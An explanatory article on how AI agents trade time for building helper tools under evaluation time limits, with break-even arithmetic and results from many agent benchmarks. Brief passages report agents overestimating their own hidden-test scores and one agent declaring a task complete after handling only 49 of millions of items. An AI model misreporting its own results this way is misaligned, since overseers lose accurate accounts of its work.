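# How AI agents prepare under time limits, and how evaluations should account for it

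## What counts as preparation in a timed evaluation

A timed evaluation measures how much of a task an AI agent completes within a time limit. An AI agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads the current state of its task, takes an action, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Many agents can write and run programs, which gives them a choice about how to use their time.

Suppose an agent has an hour to extract the date and total from each of 400 invoices with similar layouts. It can start copying them by hand, or it can spend 20 minutes writing a script to extract them, test the script on a few invoices and then run it on the rest. After the first 20 minutes, the agent that chose the script has no results to submit. Whether it finishes more invoices by the end of the hour than it would have by copying depends on how many there are and how much time the script saves on each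 one. The script is a *helper tool*, which is a program, simulator or set of tests that an agent builds for its own use during a task, and the 20 minutes are *preparation*.

A language model alone could do none of this. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as having no memory across calls and no ability to act on its own. The *harness*, the software around the model, runs the loop, passes commands to the tools and manages the model's input at each step. Evaluating "an agent" therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. If only one of two harnesses contains an invoice reader, the same model will score differently in each. The scores alone will not show why, but the *transcript*, the record of an agent's messages, commands and results during a run, may.

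*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science competitions, gives the agent 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to read the task, train a model, improve it and write a submission file. Scoring happens afterwards and does not count towards the limit. An agent that overruns by more than a short grace period gets a timeout, even if a submission file exists. *BIABench* (2026), which tests image analysis in biology with a limit of up to four hours, instead scores whatever files the agent has written by the cut-off. Under that rule, an agent that copies invoices by hand always has some work to score, while one still debugging its script has none. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) allows 4 to 18 hours for each of its 26 engineering tasks.

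A timed evaluation can have two different time limits. The *stated limit* is the one given in the agent's instructions, and the *enforced limit* is the point at which the evaluation stops the run. An evaluator can change one without changing the other.

### What a limit counts

Most people take "an hour" to mean wall-clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock. Wiedmann and colleagues limit wall-clock time to 5, 10 or 20 minutes instead of limiting the number of steps, because one step may be a quick look at a file and the next may retrain a specialist model. Measured this way, the invoice script takes its full 20 minutes. Wall-clock time doesn't measure how much computing the agent uses or how many programs it runs at once.

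Clock time includes delays that have nothing to do with the agent, such as a queue at the company that serves the model. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore also measures working time, which UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines as clock time minus waiting. Waiting includes failed requests and their retries, and the minutes a person takes to approve a command. But background programs in the agent's sandbox can keep running during a wait without adding to working time, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI advises always setting an ordinary time limit as well.

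Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are a natural thing to limit when the model does nothing except think. *Timely Machine* (2026) gives the reason why they stop being a good substitute for time once the model has tools. The total time of a run is

$$T = G + U,$$

where G is the time the model spends generating text, added up over all its steps, and U is the time its tools take to run, added up in the same way. Without tools U is zero. With them it can be large, and a token limit misses all of it: a script that grinds away for half an hour adds only the few lines of output that come back to the model. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement of agents on reasoning problems, the agent system OpenCode used 24.6% fewer output tokens per attempt than the plain "Direct" setup with the same Qwen model, and took 49.6% longer. Token limits also differ among themselves. A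 limit on all tokens charges for the growing conversation that the model reads again at every call; a limit on output tokens does not. Inspect lets the evaluator pick either, or a weighted mix.

A limit on actions depends on what the harness counts as an action, and harnesses can define it differently. *BIABench* logs turns and tool calls only for diagnosis, because the agents it tests define them differently. The budget in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) counts requests to the model but not shell commands, so an agent that packs a dozen commands into one request uses only one request from its budget.

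The choice of unit matters most in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of small games that come without instructions. It counts only the moves that a player sends to the game, so reasoning and tool calls don't count. The score for a level is the square of the ratio between a strong human tester's move count and the agent's. If the human clears a level in 10 moves and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent with access to code can therefore write its own copy of the game, test plans on the copy for any length of time, and send the real game only the plan that worked. *Memento 3* (2026), a system that uses such copies, states that building the copy, running it locally and replaying past moves add nothing to the action count, but resets of the real game do.

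That leaves simulated time, where the environment has its own clock and the evaluator decides what moves it. *GPTNT* (2026), a game in which agents work together to defuse a bomb, has two modes. The default uses a *live clock*, which keeps running while the models generate text. The other uses a *paused clock*, which stops during generation and then jumps forward by a fixed amount per turn, so a model can think longer without using more of the bomb's time. Much of the testing of computer-using agents also works like a paused clock. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) lists OSWorld, WebArena and seven other benchmarks in which the agent takes exactly one action after each observation before receiving the next.

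Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, add a third arrangement, a clock that runs on tokens. If the model generates n tokens before it acts, the action lands after a delay of

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa},$$

with κ set to 64 tokens per simulated second in the main experiments. A model that spends 640 tokens deliberating acts ten seconds late, whatever the speed of the servers. On this benchmark of 50 games and web tasks, Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70% of tasks with the clock paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% when the environment moved on in real time. Even the live clock leaves something out, since the time the interface needs to carry out a click does not move it. *Gaia2* (2026) gets around server outages in another way: it pauses its clock while a model responds and then moves it on by a matching amount.

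Evaluators often set more than one limit. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) stops coding agents at 250 steps or two hours, whichever comes first, and sets no separate limit on the total tokens they generate.

### Who prepares, and when

Preparation is work that does not itself complete any part of the scored task but makes later work on it faster or better. A useful test is whether the grader would accept the result as part of the task. If an agent must record the dates and totals from a set of invoices, copying them from ten invoices by hand is task work, even if it teaches the agent the layout. Writing a script to extract them is preparation, because the grader wants the dates and totals. If the assignment were to write a program that reads invoices, the same script would be the task.

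One task in *OWE-Bench* includes both kinds of work. The agent has up to eight hours to design an electric aircraft, and it cannot run the simulator that will grade the design. It can measure parts on test benches, write its own models of the physics and fly a few practice flights. The physics models are preparation because the simulator grades only the aircraft. Thinking about a plan is also preparation, but it is harder to study than helper tools, which an evaluator can take away to see what difference they made.

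The same help can come from different people, or from the agent at different times. What matters for the clock is whether the work falls inside the *timed phase*, the part of a run whose duration counts towards the limit or the score. For the invoices:

| Preparation | Who did it | When | Does the hour include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness comes with an invoice reader | The developer | Before the timed phase | No |
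| The agent has a script left over from last month's invoices | The agent, in an earlier run | Before the timed phase | No, apart from finding and loading it |
| The agent studies sample invoices before the clock starts | The agent, in this run | Before the timed phase | No |
| The agent writes a script in the first 20 minutes | The agent, in this run | Inside the timed phase | Yes |
| The agent starts a second attempt with the script from its first | The agent, in an earlier run | Between attempts | Only if both attempts share the hour |
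| The developer rewrites the instructions after reading a failed transcript | The developer | Between attempts | No |

*Carry-over* is the tools, notes and other results that an agent keeps from one task or attempt to the next. An evaluator can also grant a *preparation budget*, a fixed allowance of time, tokens or attempts before the timed phase starts. This at least quantifies work that the time limit doesn't cover.

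### Agents that write their own tools

Agents built their own tools well before the current generation of models. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) distinguishes CREATOR and CRAFT, which made tools for the immediate problem and typically did not keep them, from Voyager, which accumulated its tools as code in a simulated world.

*DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps the tools it writes. Every action the agent takes is a piece of Python. If no existing function will do, the agent writes a new one with a one-line description, and the system stores it. On later tasks, the agent can search the store and retrieve the ten functions whose descriptions best match its query. For the main test on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, Nguyen and colleagues let the agent build its library on one set of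 questions, then froze the library and tested the agent on another set. No test question could benefit from tools written for a different test question. But the agent did all its library building before the test, so timing only the test would have left that work out.

They also measured how much the library of stored functions raised the score. With GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, the full system answered 41.8% of the validation questions, compared with 38.8% without the library. It answered 23.0% without the tools that human experts had supplied at the start, such as a web browser and a file reader. In that system at least, the developer's preparation raised the score far more than the agent's did.

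Since then, agents have begun making tools during the run itself. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) gives a coding agent little more than a command line, and the agent writes its own scripts while fixing a software fault, so there is no separate training stage to leave untimed. The scripts may not be good. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) found that even leading models struggled to produce precise interfaces or working logic when they had to build a tool in one shot. An agent in a live run can test and fix a script, which is easier than getting it right the first time, but the fixing also takes time. Some of what agents now make is hardly a program. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and developed its own shorthand while playing.

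### What people mean by an inflated score

Critics often call a high score inflated. When the criticism concerns preparation, they may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

One complaint is that the score depends on work that nobody counted. Suppose the invoice test limits the agent to 50 actions, and the agent uses one of them to launch a program that runs all night. The action count is accurate but is a poor measure of effort. *ARC-AGI-3* explicitly folds time, computing and risk into a single count of moves. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its runs cost $19,000 or $26,000 depending on the harness, and the leaderboard plots cost on a separate axis from the score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model learns as cheaply as a person. A score can also leave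 out the developer's labour. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps harnesses built for its games off the official leaderboard, partly because their scores would reflect the human intelligence that went into designing them.

People also call a score "inflated" when the agents being compared had unequal chances to prepare. In September 2026, a widely shared comparison put GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses. Sol used ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Astra used the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score,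 but the gap is much smaller. In the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had looked at the same difference and taken the opposing view, that the standard score was too low to begin with. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game in a harness that retains its reasoning. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. Both sides can accept that the treatment was unequal and still disagree about which harness gives the fair score.

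The remaining complaint is that a score may be accurate for the test but not carry over to work where preparation is impossible or useless. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built around three of the public games. ARC Prize then tested it on games the researchers had not seen. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

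The results in *OWE-Bench* support the same conclusion, though less directly. Cole and colleagues scored each solution on the cases the agent could test against and on *hidden cases*, which it could neither see nor query while it worked. Solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases on average, and the models overestimated their own hidden scores by 21 points. Helper tools tuned to the visible cases may account for part of that drop, but the comparison does not separate their effect from that of anything else the agent may have overfitted to those cases. The fall from 70% to 14% in *Realtime-Bench* concerns a different obstacle, an environment that keeps changing while the model thinks.

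The complaint about transfer can apply to a score even when the other two do not. Suppose every agent has the same command line and the same hour of clock time, and one wins by writing the invoice script. The 20 minutes it spent on the script count toward its hour, and its rivals could have done the same. But if the next job is a dozen invoices in a dozen layouts, the winning score will still be a poor predictor of how well the agent does.

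## When building a tool first pays

A little arithmetic shows when a helper tool such as the invoice script is worth the time it takes to build. Suppose an item takes $h$ minutes by hand and $t$ minutes with a tool, and the tool takes $c$ minutes to build. Doing $N$ items by hand takes $Nh$ minutes, while building the tool and then using it takes $c + Nt$. Building is quicker when $c + Nt < Nh$, which is to say when

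$$N > \frac{c}{h-t}.$$

The tool saves $h - t$ minutes on each item, so the fraction is the number of items at which the time saved equals the time spent building it.

Under a time limit, what matters is how many items the agent finishes. Let $T$ now stand for the limit, and suppose there are more items than the agent can get through. By hand it finishes $T/h$ of them. With the tool it finishes $(T-c)/t$, provided the limit is longer than the build. The two are equal at

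$$T = \frac{ch}{h-t},$$

which is also how long the break-even number of items takes by hand.

Suppose, for example, that each invoice is a long file that takes 6 minutes to process by hand or 1 minute with a script, and the script takes 20 minutes to write. Writing the script saves time overall if there are more than 20/(6 − 1) = 4 files. If there are more files than the agent can finish, writing the script lets it finish more of them when the time limit is longer than 20 × 6/5 = 24 minutes. In 60 minutes, the agent finishes 10 files by hand, or 40 if it writes the script first.

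Under the rule, every finished item counts as correct. If an agent working by hand gets only half its files right, each correct file takes 12 minutes on average, and an accurate script recovers its build time by the second file instead of the fifth.

*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the break-even number for real programs, in tokens rather than minutes. Its agents carry out small jobs on a phone, a desktop or a website, such as adding a contact or saving a memo, and read a screenshot at every step. The system turns three completed runs of a job into a program that repeats it with new inputs. The programs that worked had saved as many tokens as it took to build them after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 uses if the three example runs are counted. All of them saved more than 93% of the agent's tokens on each use, so low token use per run is a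 poor guide to how soon a program breaks even. The programs were also more reliable, succeeding on 178 of 180 phone jobs, against 157 for the agent.

### When the tool might not work

With a limit of 30 minutes, the agent finishes 5 files by hand or 10 with the script. Now suppose the script may turn out to be useless, and the agent only discovers this at the deadline. If the script works with probability $p$, the agent finishes $10p$ files on average, so building beats working by hand only if the script works more than half the time. For any limit longer than the build, the condition is

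$$p > \frac{tT}{h(T-c)}.$$

At 60 minutes a one-in-four chance is enough to break even. At 24 minutes the script has to be a certainty.

If an agent learns sooner, at minute 20, that its script is broken, it can still work by hand for the last ten minutes and finish 1.7 files on average. The script then needs only a 40% chance of working, rather than 50%, to match working by hand. The average may also be the wrong measure. If passing an evaluation only requires finishing at least five files in 30 minutes, the agent should work by hand, however likely the script is to work, because doing so guarantees a pass.

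These odds are not far-fetched. Of the 20 building attempts that Ming and colleagues recorded, 11 produced a program that passed its checks. The failures were expensive, too. With one of the three models, DeepSeek Flash, the median failed attempt used 6.6 times as many tokens as the median successful one. That comparison runs across different jobs, so hard jobs may explain both the failure and the cost. Still, a builder who keeps trying has to pay for the failures. If a successful attempt costs $C$, a failed one costs $C_{\text{fail}}$ and each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected cost of getting a working tool is

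$$C + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)C_{\text{fail}}.$$

If each attempt at the invoice script has an even chance of success and a failed attempt also takes 20 minutes, the expected building time doubles to 40 minutes and the break-even point doubles to 8 files. If failures take 6.6 times as long as successes, the break-even point rises to about 30 files.

A tool can also work but be ready too late. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 10 hours and 5 million tokens to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million short items, with tasks such as finding a product's material in its listing. Asking the model about every item would have taken far more than 5 million tokens, so the agents had to build something that used fewer. In the best result, on the product listings, Claude Opus 5 kept over 95% of the accuracy it has when asked about each item separately, at roughly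 1/889 of the estimated cost. But 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered an output file, even though the agents could check their remaining budget at any time.

To test whether more budget would have helped, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but did not stop them when it ran out. Some improved a great deal. Opus 5's score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But across all 60 runs, 47 still fell clearly short of the model's item-by-item accuracy, compared with 48 before, so most of the shortfall came from tools that weren't very good. In 31 of the original runs, the agent did worse than a simple fixed procedure that used the same number of tokens to label examples and train a small model on them.

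### How the limit can reverse a ranking

Now give the invoice files to two agents, one that always works by hand and one that always writes the script. The numbers are the same invented ones as before, rounded down to whole files:

| Time limit | Files by hand | Files with the script | Chance of working needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 0 | Building cannot pay |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 0 | Building cannot pay |
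| 24 minutes | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 40 | 25% |

A *score-time curve* plots the score an agent reaches at each of several time limits. The first agent's curve climbs steadily, while the builder's is flat for 20 minutes and then rises steeply, crossing the first agent's at 24 minutes. Two evaluators can therefore measure both agents correctly and still disagree. One who sets a 20-minute limit will conclude that the builder can't do the task at all, while one who sets an hour will conclude that it is four times as good as the first agent.

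The gap can close again at long limits. If the folder holds only 40 files, the builder finishes at 60 minutes and the other agent at 240, so both get full marks under any limit over 240 minutes.

Agents also choose how good a tool to build. The best choice depends on the time limit in the same way, so an agent that doesn't know its limit can't choose well. For example, a rougher script might take 10 minutes to write and leave 3 minutes of work on each file. Working by hand would then be best for limits under 20 minutes, the rough script for limits between 20 and 25 minutes, and the careful script for limits above 25.

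When two real models swap places as the time limit grows, preparation is one possible reason, but the swap alone doesn't prove it. A model that spends a long time reading or thinking before it produces anything will also have a flat start to its curve.

### The door-and-key experiment

*Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) uses a small text game to test whether models build a tool when it is worth building. The agent has 36 actions to open eight locked doors. It can examine an object, combine two objects, or use an object on a door. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

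There are two ways to win. Examining a door turns up the key to a random door, often one the agent already has. The agent can simply keep examining until it has a full set. The first key is always new, but the last missing one takes eight tries on average. For $n$ doors, this route takes an expected

$$nH_n + n, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n},$$

actions, where the extra $n$ is for opening the doors. That comes to about 30 for eight doors.

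Examining a door also produces a part. The parts come in three types, and one pair of types combines into a machine that produces the right key for any door. With the machine, each door takes two actions, one to get the key and one to use it. Combining the parts takes one more action, so the best case for $n$ doors is $2n + 1$ actions, or 17 for eight doors. With two doors, both routes take 5 actions. With three or more, the machine takes fewer.

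A competent builder needs 18 to 21 actions, depending on how many pairs it has to try, so the budget of 36 leaves it at least 15 to spare. The budget is also about 1.2 times the expected number of actions for the slow route. An agent that ignored the machine and took the slow route without mistakes would open all eight doors within the budget in about 82% of games.

Klein-Seetharaman gave the parts, the recipe and the machine new random names in every episode to stop models from relying on games they had read about in training. The doors and keys kept plain numbers so that the slow route was always easy to understand. Five models each played eight episodes, and all got the same eight sets of names.

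| Model | Opened every door | Built the machine | Actions that made no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 37% |

The models used the machine whenever they had built it. They did worse because they wasted actions on combining parts that don't fit, reopening a door, or making a key they already held. Gemini 2.5 Pro built the machine most often but tied for the fewest wins. Only Sonnet and Opus won without the machine, so Gemini must have run out of actions in four of the seven episodes in which it built one.

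This is why Klein-Seetharaman calls the build rate a weak signal by itself. An agent can find the recipe only by trying combinations, and there are just three pairs to try, so one that combines things at random will eventually build the machine. The build rate doesn't distinguish an agent that saw the opportunity early from one that built the machine by chance with too few actions left to benefit. It also counts against an agent that wins without the machine.

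Eight episodes are too few to rank the models, since luck could easily account for a difference of two or three wins. The experiment also used only one game and one budget.

### More episodes, and a different puzzle

A larger version of the game followed. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, ran 180 episodes per model, with 9 to 11 doors and two to four types of part. They split the chance of winning, $S$, into

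$$S = CRE + G.$$

$C$ is the chance that the agent ever holds both of the right parts. $R$ is the chance that it builds the machine once it holds them, and $E$ is the chance that it wins once it has built the machine. $G$ is the chance that it wins without the machine. Larger models generally won more often, but they were less likely to build the machine when they held the parts. Opus built it less often than the smaller Haiku, as in the pilot, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion version.

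Not building did lower the chance of finishing in time. With ten doors and four types of part, the slow route takes about 39 actions on average and the machine route at most about 32. On the budget of 47 actions, the slow route has an 81% chance of collecting every key in time. A builder would have a 99% chance of finding all four types of part with enough actions left to finish.

But the agents didn't know this. Their instructions listed the verb "combine" but didn't mention a machine. The second experiment in *Lomekwi* shows more clearly how much that matters. The agent had to do a long division and could call several tools with meaningless names, one of which would return the answer. The largest Qwen3.5 model found the right tool in only 2% of cases. It's hard to call that a mistake, because the model won 88% of the time overall, nearly always by doing the division itself. When Klein-Seetharaman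 and colleagues told it that one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which, it found the tool 60% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents think of building tools on their own therefore has to be careful with the instructions. *SkillCraft* (2026), for instance, lets its agents decide whether to save a reusable script, but its prompt advises them to create one for repetitive work.

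The new names also affected the results. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave Opus the same games with three kinds of label. It won 24 of 40 with invented words, 26 of 40 with single letters and none of 40 with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", because it lost track of what it was holding. The invented words caused a different problem, leading Opus to make up a fantasy story with magical objects that weren't in the game. Relabelling keeps a model from recalling an answer, but it can introduce failures unrelated to building tools. Some of the wasted actions in the pilot may have come from its labels.

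### When the agent doesn't know how much work is coming

The break-even rule depends on the number of items, which the agent often can't know. It then faces what mathematicians call the rent-or-buy problem. A skier who may go home any day has to choose between renting skis again and buying a pair. The classic advice is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buy.

For the invoices, that means doing four files by hand and then writing the script. If only one more file arrives, the agent will have spent 24 + 20 + 1 = 45 minutes, whereas writing the script at the start would have taken 25. However many files arrive, this plan always takes less than twice as long as the best plan in hindsight. But it can fail under a deadline. If the limit is 30 minutes, an agent that waits until minute 24 no longer has time to write the script.

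Ming and colleagues tested a more elaborate rule, which estimates future use from how often a job has come up so far and accounts for the tokens used in failed attempts. They simulated it with measured token counts, following the order of events in four real activity logs. On average, it used 17.3% fewer tokens than never building a program. A rule that tried to build as soon as it had three example runs used more tokens than never building in all twelve combinations of log and model. Because a fixed rule made the decisions in each simulation, the results are better evidence about the value of waiting than about agents' judgement.

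*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests models' own judgement of when to build a tool. Each session has 60 maths problems of eight types, three common and five rare, but the agent isn't told which are which. It may write at most three scripts, each of which solves every later problem of its type. In another version, coloured balls replace the problems and the agent chooses which three colours to keep. With the balls, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly waited for a colour to come up again, and made only 4% to 28% of their choices the first time a colour appeared. When they had to write working scripts, they wrote 88% to 100% of them the first time a problem type appeared.

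It is less clear how many points the models lose by building too early. In the streams Wang and Xu designed, where a rare type always appears among the first three problems, waiting for a type to appear a second time scores 43.0 points on average, and building at first sight scores 34.6. But for an agent that doesn't know how common each type is, waiting has only a slightly higher expected score, 37.0 against 36.7. Building at first sight was a poor choice for this test, but not obviously foolish given what the models knew.

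A follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5 gives stronger evidence. Wang and Xu charged 24 points per tool, so much that the best plan was almost never to buy. In a version of the maths test that required code but didn't check it, Haiku still bought at 98.6% of its first-sight opportunities and finished with a net loss of 38.5 points. With the balls, it bought at only 5.7% of them but still finished with a net loss of 33.4 points, because it looked first and then bought anyway.

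Agents can also misjudge the amount of work when they have access to all of it. In one run of *Agent in a Bottle*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of items, saw the first 49 lines and missed the warning that there were more. It answered 49 items and declared the task complete with almost all of its token budget unused. Not building a tool would have been reasonable if the file had contained only 49 items.

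Other agents underinvest over a longer stretch. *SidConArena* (2026) describes a typical run of its trading game in which the agent made choices that looked sensible each turn but didn't acquire productive assets early, so it had little to convert into points at the end. Coding agents sometimes rebuild a tool instead of reusing it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents rewrote nearly identical scripts in 51% to 68% of tasks in one harness, where the rewriting accounted for 8% to 10% of the total cost, and in 21% of tasks in another. Many of these repeats were small corrections to a script the agent had just written, but 22% to 35% came at least six steps later, when a saved copy might have spared the agent the work.

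## Deciding when the clock starts and what it counts

An agent that writes the invoice script produces no results in its first 20 minutes, and an evaluator can treat those minutes in four ways. The evaluator can count them in full by starting the clock before the agent begins the script, or give every agent the same preparation time and start the clock afterwards. The evaluator can also divide the 20 minutes among all the sessions in which the agent will use the script, or leave them uncounted.

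The table applies these rules to the long files from the previous section, which each take 6 minutes by hand and 1 minute with the script.

| How the evaluator treats the build | Files in 15 minutes | Files in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No build: the agent works by hand | 2 | 10 |
| The build counts in full | 0 | 40 |
| The agent gets 10 minutes before the clock starts and finishes the script on the clock | 5 | 50 |
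| Four sessions share the cost of the build | 10 | 55 |
| The build doesn't count | 15 | 60 |

Leaving the build out adds 20 files to any score with a limit above 20 minutes. How much that matters depends on the limit $T$. If the build takes $c$ minutes, the uncounted score is larger than the full count by a factor of

$$\frac{T}{T-c}.$$

Leaving out the build inflates the builder's count by a factor of 1.09 at four hours, 1.5 at one hour, 3 at 30 minutes and 6 at 24 minutes. Below 20 minutes, the builder would reach the deadline with no files done, but leaving out the build makes it appear to beat the agent working by hand by 15 files to 2. Evaluators therefore have more need to know what happened before the clock started when the limit is shorter.

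The right rule depends on how the work arrives. If someone hands the agent an unfamiliar folder and a deadline, the build should count in full. If similar folders arrive every month, it makes more sense to share the cost. With $K$ sessions of length $T$ and $t$ minutes per file, each session yields

$$\frac{T - c/K}{t}$$

files. One session gives the full count, and a very large number gives almost the uncounted score. But this is an average over all the sessions, and an agent with 15-minute sessions would still have no script at the end of the first one. A separate budget suits jobs with a quiet period beforehand, such as a robot that an agent can program overnight for the morning shift. If the budget is 20 minutes or more, the scores match the uncounted ones, but every agent has had the same allowance and readers know how large it was.

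### A separate budget for building

Some timed phases move too fast for a language model to think, let alone build anything. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies 170 tasks in browser games that keep running while the model thinks. The agent sees only the screen.

In the main condition, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters writes a program to play the game. It can test the code on screenshots it already has, but it has to submit the program to see how the game responds. Submitting freezes the code, which then plays for up to 60 seconds without the model's help. Every 200 milliseconds, the system takes the latest screenshot and sends the next action to the game. Afterwards, the model gets a recording and can revise the program. It has eight submissions and 262,144 output tokens in all, and it never sees the official score.

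One program for the number puzzle 2048 took a median of 5.47 milliseconds to return a move, while a typical request took about four seconds when the same Qwen model played the games directly. The system let the model queue actions in advance, but even in the best configuration the queue was empty 43% of the time.

Across the 170 tasks, the programs made 47.80% progress towards the goal on average, compared with 30.90% for direct play. But the direct player was a much smaller 2-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues had trained on other games. When the 27-billion-parameter model took both roles on a subset of 31 tasks, the programs made 32.30% progress, compared with 26.46% for direct play. The 95% interval for that difference is −1.6 to 13.2 points, so the advantage may be small or absent.

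Building runs and direct runs also had different chances to retry. A building run is scored on its best submission from up to eight minutes of play, while a direct run is a single three-minute episode. If the direct player could also keep its best result on each task from four episodes, it would score 36.89% on the 31 tasks, compared with 32.30% for an average building run. On all 170 tasks, the small model would score 44.57%, which would remove most of the programs' lead. This comparison unfairly favors direct play, since four episodes take twelve minutes, but it shows how much picking the best attempt can raise a score.

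An evaluator could also score the last submission instead of the best. That would be stricter, because programs that have reached the goal don't always reach it again. In a Snake task with a goal of six apples, one developer's last four submissions collected six, six, four and six.

Counting the development time in full would be far harsher. Qiu and colleagues cap tokens rather than minutes, but their figures allow a rough conversion. In direct play, the 27-billion-parameter model produced about 70 to 90 tokens a second. At that rate, it would take most of an hour to use its full token allowance. A three-minute game would end long before the program was ready, though the delay would hardly matter if the game ran all day.

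The size of the budget affects the score too. In the game Edge Surf, where the goal was 800 points, one developer's first program scored 751 and its revision scored 893, so the developer would have failed if only one submission had been allowed. Running the whole process four times and keeping the best result raised average progress from 47.80% to 65.21%. Evaluations that use a separate budget should therefore report its size with the score.

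These caps did not cover the recording that the developer started with, which showed the small model playing the game for up to 60 seconds. Excluding it from the caps made little difference here, because developers that started from a single screenshot did just as well, at 32.26%.

### Choosing the unit for the budget

A budget limits only the resource it counts. In *ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026), coding agents write programs for a two-armed robot and may ask a person to put the objects back in place at most ten times per task. Attempts made without this help don't count toward the limit, and neither do demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot's arms through the task. The budget therefore doesn't limit how much an agent can practise if it can put the objects back itself.

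The ACE-CaP Team also reports the hours and output tokens each program took to develop, and the two measures can disagree about which method is cheaper. For plugging a charger into a socket, the team compared development with and without an optional simulator:

| Development method | Success in 30 trials | Hours | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot only | 86.7% | 3.7 | 0.73 million |
| Simulator available on request | 100% | 2.6 | 1.09 million |

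A three-hour cap would have forced the agent without the simulator to stop early, while a million-token cap would have done the same to the agent with it. The success rates come from one development run per method, so another run could reverse their order, but the example shows how the choice of unit can favour one kind of preparation over another.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, count the steps their agent takes in the environment during development, including steps in failed attempts, but not the time it spends thinking. The agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, can read the source code of a game or simulator before it writes a program to play it. If it writes a good program from the source code alone, its preparation counts as zero steps, however long it thought.

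That unit makes sense for Zhang and colleagues because they compare the agent with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and often needs an enormous number of trials. It would be the wrong unit for someone waiting for the program. They also test intermediate versions of each program on fresh starting conditions and hide the results from the agent. This gives a score at several levels of preparation, so a reader with a smaller budget can look up the score for that budget.

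### Programs written before the job

The running times reported in *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) leave out the long period of practice that produced the robot programs. During this practice, coding agents try a task on a pair of real robot arms, study the failures and rewrite the code. The finished program still reads the cameras and corrects its movements, but it runs without a language model.

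Wang and colleagues compared these programs with an agent that writes code during the job and with GPT-6 Astra choosing each action directly. On tic-tac-toe and stacking five blocks, writing code during the job took about 4.6 to 5 times as long as running the finished program, and choosing each action directly took 9.9 to 11.5 times as long.

The program took a median of 2.99 minutes to complete one stacking cycle, including taking the tower down again, and the agent that wrote code during the job took 13.7. The agent spent 10.6 of those minutes thinking. The remaining 3.1 minutes are close to the program's total, so the program was faster mostly because the thinking had been done beforehand.

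Wang and colleagues state that the comparison excludes development time. The agents took about 1.5 hours to reach their first complete success at collecting blocks in a bowl, and 45 hours at pushing a T-shaped object to a target. In stacking, using a program developed beforehand saves 10.7 minutes per run compared with writing code on the spot. At that rate, a program that took 1.5 hours to develop would make up that time on the ninth run, and one that took 45 hours would need 253 runs. The finished programs would need even more runs, because the agents kept improving them after the first success.

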